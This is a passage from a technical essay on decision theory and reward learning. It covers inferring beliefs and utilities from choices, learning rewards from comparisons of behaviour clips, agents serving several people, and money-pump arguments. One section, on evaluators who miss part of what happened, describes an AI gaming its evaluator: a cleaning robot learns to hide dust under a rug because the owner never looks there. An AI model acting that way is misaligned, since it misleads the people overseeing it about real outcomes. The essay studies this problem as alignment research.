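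In the two-door example, suppose an agent gives L a probability of 0.6 and values the prize at 1 behind either door. Setting $c(L) = \tfrac56$ and $c(R) = \tfrac54$ produces an agent that thinks the two states are equally likely but values the prize at 1.2 behind the left door and 0.8 behind the right.

| Option | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Open left | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 |
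| Open right | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
| Follow a clue that is right 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.48 + 0.32 = 0.8 |
| Take the prize for certain | 1 | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 |

These agents make the same choices whatever prizes, clues or lotteries they are offered. With other values of $c$, the same behaviour fits any probability for L strictly between 0 and 1.

### What Savage's theorem takes for granted

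Savage's theorem does not rule this out. It starts from preferences between acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every state, and derives a single probability distribution and a utility function. But the distribution is unique only if the utility of an outcome is the same in every state. The uniqueness result therefore does not cover the second agent above, whose utilities depend on the state.

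Two of Savage's axioms come close to excluding such agents. One requires that an agent that prefers $x$ to $y$ also prefers getting $x$ to getting $y$ in any event it thinks possible. The other requires that the event an agent would rather bet on doesn't change with the prize. An agent that prefers an umbrella to an ice cream only when it rains violates the first axiom. The second agent in the table satisfies both, because dividing all the utilities in a state by a positive number never reverses a ranking within that state. Baccelli (2019) concludes in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that the observed choices don't determine which of the rival pairs is correct. He quotes Edi Karni, who calls state-independent utility a convention that the axioms do not imply.

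Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane illustrated the problem with two currencies. Suppose an agent is indifferent between winning a dollar if some event happens and winning a dollar if it doesn't. If dollars are equally valuable in both cases, the event has probability ½. Suppose also that a crown will be worth one dollar if the event happens and two dollars if it doesn't. The agent is then indifferent between winning two crowns if the event happens and one crown if it doesn't, since either prize would be worth two dollars. An onlooker who assumed crowns were equally valuable in both cases would infer a probability of ⅓. The agent's choices don't show which currency to treat as having a fixed value.

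In a 1971 letter to Savage, the economist Robert Aumann described a more personal case. A man's wife is about to have an operation that she has an even chance of surviving. He knows the odds, but he would rather bet on her survival than on a fair coin, because money would mean less to him without her. If each dollar would be worth half as much to him then, his bets look like those of someone who puts her chances at

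$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = \frac23.$$

Several economists have concluded that an observer needs more than choices to separate beliefs from desires. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and David Schmeidler work within Savage's framework and derive utilities that depend on the event, with probabilities that are not unique. They then offer an economic reason for selecting one distribution. In 1983 Karni, Schmeidler and Karl Vind supplemented choices with hypothetical preferences, which people would have if someone told them the probabilities of the states. The decision theorist Robert Nau would treat probabilities as basic and rely on what people say about them.

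### Agents that can influence the odds

Jacques Drèze, who studied the problem from the early 1960s, argued that choices can identify beliefs if the agent can influence which state occurs. Suppose the agent can tip the odds at no cost. It raises the probability of L to 0.8 when it has more to win on the left, and lowers it to 0.4 when it has more to win on the right. A rival explanation of its behaviour now has to use the same factors $c(L)$ and $c(R)$ in both cases, and the new probabilities have to add up to 1 both times:

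$$0.8\,c(L) + 0.2\,c(R) = 1, \qquad 0.4\,c(L) + 0.6\,c(R) = 1.$$

The only solution is $c(L) = c(R) = 1$, which leaves the original beliefs and utilities unchanged. With $n$ states, the agent must be able to produce $n$ probability distributions, none of which is a weighted combination of the others. Baccelli proves this for agents that can influence the odds without reducing their utility by doing so, provided that how utility depends on the state does not vary with the option chosen.

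An agent in a POMDP influences later states through its actions, so an onlooker might learn something this way about what it expects its actions to do. But the agent can't influence where someone has already put the prize, so its belief about that could still be any belief that fits the table.

Drèze thought that influence was necessary as well as sufficient, and Baccelli disagrees. A cautious agent might have a range of probabilities for L, from 0.4 to 0.7, and value each option by its lowest expected utility over that range. It would use 0.4 to value a bet on the left and 0.7 for a bet on the right. Because its effective probabilities vary with the option, the same kind of equations can rule out the rival explanations, even though the agent has no influence over the prize.

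This makes the standard Bayesian agent's beliefs the hardest to infer from its choices. If the agent maximises expected utility with a single belief that gives every state some probability, its choices don't narrow down that belief at all. Baccelli doesn't consider the result encouraging for those who want to derive beliefs from behaviour. The cautious agent's range may reflect its dislike of uncertainty as well as its beliefs, and the argument still needs an assumption about utility that no choice can test.

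*A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* gives the agent richer options. The agent chooses a plan that specifies an action for each observation, together with a bet on the action's effect. Under the axioms, an onlooker can tell from the agent's preferences which bets have the same utility whatever happens. Once the onlooker has identified those bets, the preferences uniquely determine the agent's probabilities for effects and observations. The set-up resembles a POMDP, but the onlooker needs to know the agent's preferences between whole plans with bets attached, which is far more than anyone could learn by watching it act.

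### Tests for an onlooker who knows the odds

Economists who study attention often set the probabilities of the states themselves. In a typical experiment, a subject looks at a screen of red and blue dots and says which colour is more common. The experimenter decides how often each mixture appears and records the subject's answers, but can't see what the subject noticed. The data are therefore $\mu(s)$, the true frequency of each state $s$, and $P(a|s)$, how often the subject chooses action $a$ in that state.

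Caplin and Martin (2015), in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, show what such data must look like if the subject is a Bayesian who maximises expected utility. The subject must never be able to gain by switching wholesale from one action to another. For every action $a$ that the subject sometimes chooses, and every alternative $b$,

$$\sum_s \mu(s)\,P(a|s)\,[u(a,s) - u(b,s)] \ge 0.$$

This is the "no improving action switches" condition. It is necessary because each time the subject chose $a$, $a$ was at least as good as $b$ given its belief, and averaging over those occasions preserves the inequality. If the beliefs are accurate, their average gives each state the frequency with which it occurred on those occasions, which is $\mu(s)P(a|s)$ divided by the overall frequency of $a$. The condition is also sufficient because, if it holds, the subject could have received a signal that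 only recommended an action and been right to follow it.

Apply this to an agent that always opens the left door, where the prize is worth 1 and an empty room 0. If the prize is on the left 60% of the time, the sum for left against right is

$$0.6 \times (1 - 0) + 0.4 \times (0 - 1) = 0.2,$$

so the agent passes. If the prize is on the left 40% of the time, the sum is −0.2 and it fails. An agent that wants the empty room gets the opposite results. The test therefore distinguishes the two explanations at the start of this section, as long as the onlooker knows the true odds and the agent does too.

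The test also works when the agent has a clue that the onlooker never sees. Suppose the prize is on the left 60% of the time, and the agent follows a private clue that is right 80% of the time. The sum is 0.48 − 0.08 = 0.4 when the agent opens left and 0.32 − 0.12 = 0.2 when it opens right, so the agent passes. If the clue is right only 55% of the time, the sum for opening right is 0.22 − 0.27 = −0.05, so the agent fails. It would win more often by opening left even when the clue points right, and the onlooker can tell this from the records of doors and prizes alone.

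An onlooker can also use the condition in reverse to estimate unknown utilities. Suppose the two states are equally common, a prize behind the right door is worth 1, and a prize behind the left door is worth an unknown amount $x$. An agent that picks the winning door 80% of the time in each state satisfies the condition only if $x$ is between ¼ and 4. If it picks the winning door 60% of the time, $x$ must be between ⅔ and 1½. An agent that always finds the prize reveals almost nothing about $x$, since it never has to risk one prize for the other. Mistakes therefore help narrow the range of $x$, provided they come from poor information.

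The onlooker can make these estimates because it has fixed the probabilities at $\mu$, so they cannot be rescaled. In the 2011 working-paper version of the theory, Caplin and Martin call this assumption of rational expectations central. Decision makers may perceive very little, but they must understand how their perceptions relate to the consequences of their choices. An agent that wants the prize but believes it is usually on the left will fail the test if the prize is usually on the right. The onlooker may then conclude that the agent wants the empty room.

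The assumption can also change how we interpret an apparent preference. People may choose the first item on a list because they like it being first, or because they have learned that the best item often comes first. The working paper separates these two effects. In simple experiments, Caplin and Martin found that the information carried by an item's position influenced choices.

### Agents that choose what to notice

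An agent that makes many mistakes may have little interest in the outcome, or it may find paying attention too costly. Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean devised a second condition for agents that decide what to attend to. It compares several problems that the same agent faces. Let $G(A_j, \pi_k)$ be the highest average payoff available in problem $j$ with the information that the agent gathered in problem $k$, before subtracting any cost of attention. For any cycle of problems $1, 2, \ldots, J$, with problem 1 following problem $J$, the condition is

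$$\sum_{j=1}^{J} G(A_j, \pi_j) \;\ge\; \sum_{j=1}^{J} G(A_j, \pi_{j+1}).$$

Moving the information around the cycle doesn't change its total cost, because the agent would still gather each kind once. So if the move would raise the total payoff, the agent has misallocated its attention, whatever attention costs.

Suppose an agent faces two problems, one with a prize worth 1 and the other with a prize worth 10. In each, the prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. The agent finds the small prize 80% of the time and the large one 70% of the time, for an expected total of 0.8 + 7 = 7.8. Swapping its attention between the problems would give 0.7 + 8 = 8.7, so the agent fails. An agent with the two success rates reversed would pass. Both agents satisfy Caplin and Martin's condition, since neither would do better by always switching doors.

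Caplin and Dean's condition allows the agent to pay more attention when more is at stake. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2026) considers models in which higher stakes can redirect attention but not increase it. The data fit such a model exactly when they satisfy a single condition, "no improving (action or attention) switches". The agent that finds the large prize more often would fail this condition, because its 80% success with the large prize shows that it had a way of looking that would have worked equally well for the small one.

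So the same behaviour can pass one test and fail the other, depending on whether the onlooker thinks that using attention lowers the agent's utility or that attention has a fixed limit. To apply any of the three conditions, the onlooker must also know the payoffs or be able to estimate them. An experimenter can set the payoffs by paying subjects for correct answers, but someone observing an unfamiliar agent usually has no such control.

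### Choices between clips of behaviour

AI developers often train systems with a reward function that a program has learned from people's choices. People compare short clips of behaviour, and the program looks for rewards that would explain their choices. A standard method scores each clip by adding up the rewards in it, so it ignores anything the person expects to happen afterwards.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) shows why this is unrealistic. A person wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly, and each step gives a reward of −1. One clip shows a single step to the left, and the other shows two steps. Neither reaches the treasure. The shorter clip has the higher total reward, −1 compared with −2. But someone who thinks going left leads to a dead end may reasonably prefer the longer clip. Someone who thinks the robot can leave the grid on the left and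 reappear on the right, next to the treasure, will prefer the shorter one.

They propose scoring a clip by its *bootstrapped return*,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T),$$

where $r$ is the reward and $V(s_T)$ is how well the person expects things to go from the clip's last state. The person's goals are in $r$ and their beliefs about the future are in $V$, which may be wrong. An earlier proposal scored each action by how much worse it was than the best one. With that method, a program that knows the grid has solid walls has to explain why the person likes the step to the left, and it may wrongly conclude that the person finds something rewarding there.

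Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under two assumptions, if a pair $(r,V)$ fits all of a person's choices between clips, then the reward function $r$ matches the person's preferences over complete futures. The first assumption is that some reward function expresses those preferences. The second is that the person ranks clips by the futures they imagine following them, and thinks the state a clip ends in makes no difference in the long run. The theorem therefore doesn't directly cover someone who believes a wrong turn could trap the robot permanently in a worse part of the world.

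Clips help because they show outcomes as well as actions. If a person prefers a clip in which the robot opens the left-hand door and finds the prize to one in which it opens that door and finds nothing, they reveal a desire, whatever they believe about where prizes usually are. If they also prefer a clip that ends with the robot in front of the closed left-hand door to one that ends with it at the right-hand door, they reveal something about their beliefs.

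The person can even compare finding the prize on the left with finding it on the right. Savage's agents never make this comparison, because they can choose acts but not the state. Ranking clips of events the person can't bring about is closer to the hypothetical preferences that Karni, Schmeidler and Vind wanted to add. The method avoids the problem of state-dependent utility by collecting judgements that ordinary choices don't supply.

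Marklund and Van Roy tested the method with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believed the robot could pass through the walls and come out on the opposite side. The two people made different choices, but the method recovered the same reward function from both. With clips of three states, it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the range of rewards. Learning was slower when expectations about the future counted for more, and faster when both clips ended in the same state, because $V$ then cancels out.

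The simulated people chose exactly the way the program assumed, so the experiment doesn't show whether real people choose that way. Marklund and Van Roy also find that none of the three scoring methods reliably recovers people's goals when they judge each action against the best one, as in the earlier proposal, and are wrong about how the world works.

Confusing a person's goals with their expectations can lead an assistant to give the wrong help. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. To help her, an assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second. The paper proves that when people compare single steps from the same state and choose by bootstrapped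 return, the standard method can learn $V$ in place of $r$.

The paper's main example has three states. An agent spends a long time in an ordinary state with no reward, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and reaches a goal with a reward of $M$ before returning to the ordinary state. Suppose $M = 100$ and the agent has a 1% chance of leaving the ordinary state at each step. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. If the learned reward function mistakenly assigns the intermediate state a reward of 5, completing cycles appears to earn about 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state appears to earn 5. The agent therefore stays there and actually loses 1 at every step, the worst possible result. A small error can be this harmful because the agent can rarely reach the goal but can stay in the intermediate state indefinitely.

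### Evaluators who miss part of what happened

Marklund and Van Roy assume that the person sees everything the reward depends on. *When your AIs deceive you* (2024), by Leon Lang and colleagues, examines what happens without that assumption. According to Marklund and Van Roy, an agent may then have an incentive to act in ways that look good to the person evaluating it while the underlying states are bad.

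Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot, unlike a designer who sees more than the agent does, judges it by looking at the floor and never lifts the rug. Removing the dust is worth 1, and leaving it anywhere in the room is worth 0. When the floor looks clean, the owner is 90% confident that the dust is gone, and so gives the robot a score of 0.9. The robot can try to remove the dust, which works 70% of the time and otherwise leaves the dust in view, or it can sweep the dust under the rug, which always hides it.

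| Robot's method | Average score from the owner | True average value |
|---|---|---|
| Try to remove the dust | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.7 |
| Sweep it under the rug | 0.9 | 0 |

Training on the owner's scores favours the rug, even though the owner's goals are sensible. The problem is a belief that was reasonable until the robot learned to exploit it.

A program that knew the owner's belief could correct for it, but only up to a point. Let $a$ be the value of removing the dust and $b$ the value of hiding it. The owner's score for a clean floor shows only that

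$$0.9a + 0.1b = 0.9.$$

This fits both an owner who cares about hidden dust ($a = 1$, $b = 0$) and one who cares only about appearances ($a = b = 0.9$). More scores from an owner with the same belief can't distinguish the two. If the owner is only 60% confident on another day and scores a clean-looking floor at 0.6, then $0.6a + 0.4b = 0.6$, and the two equations together give $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. As in Drèze's argument, variation in the probabilities reveals the utilities. But the program has to know the owner's confidence on each occasion, which it can't get from the scores, so it would be simpler to check under the rug occasionally.

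### One agent for people who disagree

Sometimes people with different goals share an agent. If they have the same beliefs, a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi lets the agent maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, with a fixed weight for each person. Critch and Russell prove in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) that fixed weights do not work when beliefs differ. Critch derived an earlier version of this result in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017).

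Their example is a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$. They both prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

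No fixed weights on Alice's and Bob's utilities produce this policy or another that they both like as much. With a weight above ⅔ on Alice's utility, the robot always gives her the whole cake, and with a weight below ⅓ it always gives the cake to Bob. Between those limits it always splits the cake. At exactly ⅓ or ⅔ it is indifferent between two divisions, but even then either Alice or Bob, or both, expects less than 27.

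The general result concerns policies that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one person, by that person's own beliefs, without being worse for another. Each person $j$ starts with a weight $w_j$. After the agent has taken actions $a$ and received observations $o$, the weight on that person's expected utility is proportional to

$$w_j \, P_j(o \mid \text{do}(a)),$$

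where $P_j(o \mid \text{do}(a))$ is the probability that person $j$ would have given to those observations if the agent took those actions. The agent also has to use each person's own beliefs to estimate how well an action would serve that person.

If two people start with equal weights and give the first observation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their weights become 3 to 1. If they give the next observation probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, the weights return to 1 to 1. In the cake example, a red cake makes the weights 9 to 1 in Alice's favour. Her share of the weight is then above ⅔, so she gets the whole cake.

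The proof uses the geometry of the complete class theorem, with people in place of states. Because the agent can randomise between policies, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the two people's expected utilities. Critch and Russell treat the weights as probabilities. They imagine a coin, hidden from the agent, whose toss at the start determines whether the world works as Alice believes and only her utility counts, or works as Bob believes and only his does. When the agent updates its belief about how the coin landed, the weights change as the theorem describes.

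The coin is part of the hidden state, and the utility of a slice of cake depends on it. Savage's convention excludes this kind of state-dependent utility, and allowing it brings back the same ambiguity. Doubling the initial weight on Alice's utility has the same effect on the robot's choices as doubling all her utilities, so an onlooker can't tell from those choices whether the robot considers her beliefs more likely to be true or her interests more important.

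An onlooker who judged the robot by fixed weights and the actual odds would also think it wasteful. Whatever the true chance of a red cake, Alice's and Bob's average utilities add up to 30 under the bet, compared with 40 if they always split the cake. They can both expect to gain only because they disagree about the odds. Critch and Russell assume that each person knows exactly what the other believes and still doesn't want to change their own mind. They also note that the people must remain willing to keep the agreement after the agent has settled their bets.

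## Money pumps when offers or odds are unknown

A loss doesn't by itself show that an agent has chosen badly. The robot that bets on the colour of the cake gives Alice and Bob less in total than an equal split would, yet both of them want the bet. The dominance claim is about losses that the agent could have avoided with what it knew. Suppose a seller has looked behind the two doors and seen the prize on the right. The seller can sell a ticket for the left door to an agent that gives that door a probability of 0.6, and the agent loses money only because it knew less than the seller.

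### When the agent knows every offer

In Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the agent knows in advance every offer it will get. The book opens with an academic in 1955 who has an offer of a full professorship at \$5,000. The dean could also offer an associate professorship at \$5,500 or an assistant professorship at \$6,000. The academic prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because the higher rank is worth more to them than \$500. But they prefer assistant to full, because the extra \$1,000 outweighs the drop in rank. The dean charges \$20 each time to swap full for assistant, assistant for associate, and associate for full. The academic ends up with the original offer and \$60 less.

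A candidate who knows there will be exactly three offers can avoid this by working backwards. They would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would leave them with the full professorship again, \$60 poorer. They prefer to stop at the assistant professorship, so they accept only the first swap and end up with a job they prefer to the one they started with.

The dean can still make money by changing the offers. The candidate now holds the full professorship throughout, and the negotiation ends as soon as they accept anything.

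| Offer | If the candidate accepts | If the candidate refuses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | assistant | full | accept |
| Second | associate | assistant, from the third offer | accept |
| First | full, less \$20 | associate, from the second offer | accept |

The candidate immediately pays \$20 for a job they could have kept by refusing all three offers. Earlier money pumps against agents with foresight assumed that the agent would keep trusting itself to choose rationally even after an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* avoids this assumption by using problems like this one, in which the recommended choice always ends the sequence.

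In this argument, one possible situation is enough to show that a set of preferences is irrational, however unlikely that situation is. Gustafsson's conclusion is about what rationality requires, and he says explicitly that he isn't trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. Anyone who wants to predict how an agent will behave also needs to know whether it will ever face such a situation.

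The original scheme works again if the candidate doesn't know what offers are coming. A candidate who thinks each offer is probably the last will accept all three swaps and lose \$60. By Gustafsson's standard, this loss isn't evidence of irrationality, because the candidate didn't know the whole arrangement.

### Remembering a plan and having a reason to follow it

A forum question, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, asks why the candidate can't look at all the offers, choose an ending in which the dean gets nothing, and stick to that plan. Gustafsson rules this out with Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen. The questioner takes this to mean the agent has no memory, and finds the assumption very restrictive.

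One participant agrees that the memoryless setting is unrealistic and attributes this to the von Neumann–Morgenstern framework, which has no past or future. Another defends the setting as a toy problem. They argue that acyclic preferences are a useful way to describe systems that choose by predicting the effects of their choices, and that giving the agent a memory doesn't settle whether its preferences should be acyclic. A third objects that this makes the conclusion seem more natural than it is. They argue that an agent that cares about whole histories is also trying to achieve things in the world, and that money pumps have much less force against it.

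Calling the assumption "memoryless" is misleading, because the candidate may remember every offer, unlike the absent-minded driver, who can't remember whether she has passed an exit. In a reply to a similar proposal, Gustafsson wrote that his objection has nothing to do with poor memory. He thinks an option the agent turned down and can no longer have gives it no reason to choose one way or the other now.

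To follow the plan in the revised negotiation, the candidate must refuse the assistant professorship at the third offer, although they prefer it to the job they have. Gustafsson considers it irrational to choose against one's overall preference. If the candidate instead changes their preferences to fit the plan, they give up the cycle, which is what they should do according to the argument.

The candidate could also say that a job kept according to plan is a different outcome from the same job without a plan. Utility would then depend on history, as in Shah's objection. Gustafsson answers that caring about a past plan for its own sake is irrational, and acknowledges that this claim goes beyond purely formal decision theory. So even the money pump against cycles needs a premise about what an agent may rationally care about.

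### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem implies that all agents that fail to maximise expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies. The representation theorems don't involve dominated strategies, and the complete class theorem assumes complete preferences. Dutch book arguments do involve sets of bets that guarantee a loss, but they restrict an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences.

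Rohin Shah replied with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price, positive or negative, for switching from any possible world to any other, and no round trip costs it money overall. If it would pay to go from one world to a second, and from the second to a third, then it would have to be paid to go from the third back to the first. Thornley accepted the theorem but noted that it rules out only cycles. Shah had already pointed out that it assumes completeness by giving the agent a price for every switch.

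Suppose an agent prefers a violin with a bow (A+) to the same violin without one (A), but can't rank either against a canoe (B). The agent has a gap in its preferences rather than indifference, because if it were indifferent between A and B, it would prefer A+ to B. No utility function can represent these preferences. If a gap meant equal utility, A+ and A would both have the same utility as B, and therefore as each other, even though the agent prefers A+ to A.

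The agent starts with A+, a violin with a bow. Someone offers B for it, and the agent may accept because it doesn't prefer A+ to B. It may then trade B for A, a violin without a bow. The agent has lost the bow, which it could have kept by refusing both trades.

Thornley proposes that the agent never take an option worse than one it has already turned down. The agent turned down A+ when it took the canoe, so it refuses A and keeps the canoe. It has no preference between A and B, so following the rule leaves it no worse off by its own standards.

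The same holds whenever the agent knows the offers, can predict its own choices and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose it turns down X and goes on to a choice between Y and Z. It would do this only if at least one of them was not worse than X. The rule forbids choosing an option worse than X, so it could force the agent to act against a preference only if, say, Y were worse than X but better than Z. By transitivity, Z would then also be worse than X, and the agent would not have turned X down. The rule therefore affects only choices that the agent's preferences leave open.

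Gustafsson has a more elaborate pump for gaps. It uses a principle of precaution, under which the agent avoids an option that might lead to something worse than the alternative if it can't lead to anything better. Let A− be the violin with a scratch and no bow, and let B− be the canoe without its paddle. The agent can't rank any of the violins against either canoe. It holds A+, and the offers again end as soon as it accepts one.

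| Offer | If it accepts | If it refuses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | B− | A+ | either |
| Third | B | A+ or B− | accept, since B− is worse than B and A+ is no better |
| Second | A− | B | either |
| First | A | A− or B | accept, since A− is worse than A and B is no better |

The agent gives up its bow at the first offer. Thornley's rule prevents this by changing what the agent expects to do later. Under the rule, it won't take B− after turning down B, or A− after turning down A. Refusing the first offer can then lead only to A+ or B, neither of which is worse than A.

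The two sides disagree about separability again. Gustafsson replies that at the later choice the agent has no reason to rule out the worse violin, since nothing still available is better. He grants in *Money-Pump Arguments* that his argument would fail if rationality required agents to stick to a plan unless they preferred to abandon it, but he doubts that rationality requires this.

But Thornley doesn't need that requirement. He is arguing against the prediction that advanced artificial agents will have complete preferences, so he only needs to show that an agent with incomplete preferences can follow the rule and has a good reason to. His reply works less well for cycles. The rule would also protect the candidate from the dean's original scheme, because after giving up full for assistant they would refuse associate, which they rank below full. But they strictly prefer associate to assistant,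 so the rule would make them choose against that preference.

### When the next offer may not come

An agent only needs to remember its past options to avoid trading down. If it has given up A+, it can refuse any later offer of A, however unlikely that offer was. To trade up, it also has to forecast later offers. Suppose the agent starts with A and can get A+ only by accepting B first. If it trades only for things it prefers, it refuses B and keeps A.

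Wentworth had once argued that a group of traders could have incomplete preferences without being exploitable. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and Lorell argue the opposite, using two people who have to share a pizza. The group accepts a new topping only if both of them prefer it. Both like sausage best and cheese least, and they give the other three toppings these utilities:

| Topping | John | David |
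|---|---|---|
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. Mushroom is A, pepperoni is A+ and anchovy is B. John vetoes a move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a move from anchovy to pepperoni, so the group can't get from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy.

In the discussion, Thornley proposes a more general rule, which he calls Caprice. The agent rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good on every utility function and better on at least one. It chooses arbitrarily among the sequences that remain. If the group knows that both trades are coming, it accepts anchovy and then pepperoni. Wentworth objected that when someone offers the group anchovy for its mushroom pizza, it may not know whether anyone will later offer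 pepperoni.

Suppose the second offer arrives with probability $p$. If the group accepts anchovy and plans to accept pepperoni, the two expected utilities are

$$\text{John: } 3p + (1-p) = 1 + 2p, \qquad \text{David: } 2p + 3(1-p) = 3 - p.$$

Keeping the mushroom pizza gives John 2 and David 1. If $p$ is above ½, both gain by accepting, so keeping the mushroom pizza is a mistake. If $p$ is below ½, David gains and John loses, so the group can't rank the two plans.

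Thornley replies that the rule already handles this. The agent treats accepting anchovy as a lottery between pepperoni and anchovy. If it prefers that lottery to mushroom, it accepts, and if it can't rank the two, neither choice is dominated. If the agent doesn't foresee the second offer at all, it doesn't know what it has missed, so the missed pizza gives it no reason to change its preferences.

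This deals with the single decision, but Wentworth and Lorell's argument is about commitments the agent makes before any offers arrive. Suppose the group is equally likely to start with mushroom and be offered anchovy, or to start with anchovy and be offered pepperoni. It can accept or decline each offer, so it has four possible policies.

| Policy | Final pizza | John | David |
|---|---|---|---|
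| Refuse both offers | half mushroom, half anchovy | 1.5 | 2 |
| Accept only anchovy | always anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Accept only pepperoni | half mushroom, half pepperoni | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Accept both offers | half anchovy, half pepperoni | 2 | 2.5 |

Accepting both offers is better for both people than refusing both. John agrees not to veto anchovy, and in return David agrees not to veto pepperoni. The chance of anchovy stays at one half, and the other half is now the chance of pepperoni instead of mushroom.

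If the offers aren't equally likely, the group can randomise. For example, if offers to swap anchovy for pepperoni arise three times as often as offers to swap mushroom for anchovy, David can agree to allow his swap with probability ⅓. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps of this kind in its preferences has an incentive to commit to more complete ones.

### Which losses count

Refusing both offers is dominated when judged by the overall odds, but not when each starting topping is considered separately. If the group starts with mushroom, refusing leaves it with mushroom instead of anchovy. If it starts with anchovy, refusing leaves it with anchovy instead of pepperoni. The group can't compare the two toppings in either case, so it doesn't get something worse than it could have had. But accepting both offers would have replaced its half chance of mushroom with a half chance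 of pepperoni, which it prefers.

Wentworth and Lorell compare these overall odds. Thornley calls a strategy dominated if the agent strictly prefers the lottery from another available strategy. He thinks capable agents would avoid a lottery when another offers the same or better results throughout. If his agent plans before it knows which pizza it will start with, it too will reject the policy of refusing both offers, but if it applies the rule only after seeing its pizza, it may still refuse both. The two sides are therefore closer than they seem.

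Gustafsson's own standard is narrower, since he counts paying for something one could have kept for free but not failing to collect a sure gain. He has to exclude missed gains because an infinite series of offers can make even an expected-utility maximiser miss one. For example, a trader might add money at every step but take it all back, with a penalty, from anyone who never stops. Wherever the agent stops, it could have had more by stopping later. The group that keeps its mushroom pizza has only missed a gain, so it would not violate his principle.

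Even when the group commits itself, it doesn't have to adopt one lasting utility function. Each of the three undominated policies in the table maximises some weighted sum of John's and David's utilities, for the same geometric reason as in the complete class theorem. Accepting both offers is best if John's weight is between ⅓ and ⅔. But nothing so far requires the group to keep the same weights for its next set of offers.

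That changes if it plans for both sets together. Suppose the same situation arises on Monday and Tuesday, and the group accepts only pepperoni on Monday and only anchovy on Tuesday. Neither policy is dominated on its own day. Over the two days, John expects 3.5 and David 4.5. Accepting both offers on both days would have raised these to 4 and 5. An agent that plans more of its future at once is under stronger pressure to use a single set of weights, but it needs odds for all the offers in that future.

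Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge several of these requirements. John and David must have the same beliefs about which trades will come, or there may be no pair of probabilities that they both find attractive. If they disagree, they might be able to use bets or insurance instead. A commitment may also have to be a policy that responds to new information. If an offer will certainly never come, deciding in advance how to answer it has no benefit.

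Thornley adds that the odds may leave nothing to gain even when every offer is possible. He imagines someone designing a short-sighted agent that will have to choose between A and B. In half the cases, choosing B would later lead to A+, and in the other half, choosing A would lead to B+, an improved version of B. If the agent chooses A with probability $q$, its chance of missing an improvement is

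$$\tfrac12 q + \tfrac12(1-q) = \tfrac12,$$

whatever $q$ is. If the first case has probability 0.6, always choosing B reduces the chance to 0.4. So for a short-sighted agent of this kind, a commitment helps only if some offers are more likely than others. Even then, Thornley says, this is a reason for the designer to fill the gap, and the designer may have reasons to leave it open. He hopes to use such gaps to build AI systems that don't resist being switched off.

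The rule may close some gaps by itself. A reader of *Why Not Subagents?* pointed out that every choice adds to the list of options the agent has turned down, so its behaviour may eventually look like that of an agent with complete preferences. An agent that swapped A+ for a canoe will refuse the plain violin from then on, as if it preferred the canoe. Thornley agreed but thought the process might take a very long time or never finish. An agent with gaps also seems to have no reason to keep them, a related problem that he regards as unsolved.

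### When the odds themselves are unknown

These calculations assumed that the agent could put a probability on each offer, but often it can't. Daniel Ellsberg described the standard example in 1961. One urn contains equal numbers of red and black balls, and another contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. Someone will draw a ball from each. You can choose one of three tickets. The first pays \$100 if the ball from the known urn is red, the second if the ball from the unknown urn is red, and the third if the ball from the unknown urn is black. Many people prefer the first ticket to either of the others.

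No single probability fits this preference. If the unknown ball is red with probability $r$, preferring the first ticket to the second implies that $r$ is below ½, and preferring it to the third implies that $1-r$ is below ½. Such a person is ambiguity-averse, meaning that they prefer to bet on known odds. A cautious agent, like the one that bet on the two doors, might give red a range of probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6. If it values each ticket at its lowest expected value, the ticket on the known urn is worth \$50 to it and each of the others is worth \$40.

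In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue that this behaviour amounts to "throwing away utility", which Ellsberg denied. They start with an agent that prefers betting on the known urn to betting on the unknown urn, whether the bet is on red or black. They then ask what happens if the agent learns whether the two balls have the same colour.

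If the colours match, a ticket on red pays in exactly the same cases whichever urn it is for, so the agent should be indifferent between the two red tickets, and likewise between the two black ones. If the colours differ, red from the known urn pays exactly when black from the unknown urn does, and black from the known urn pays exactly when red from the unknown urn does. The agent must then do one of two things:

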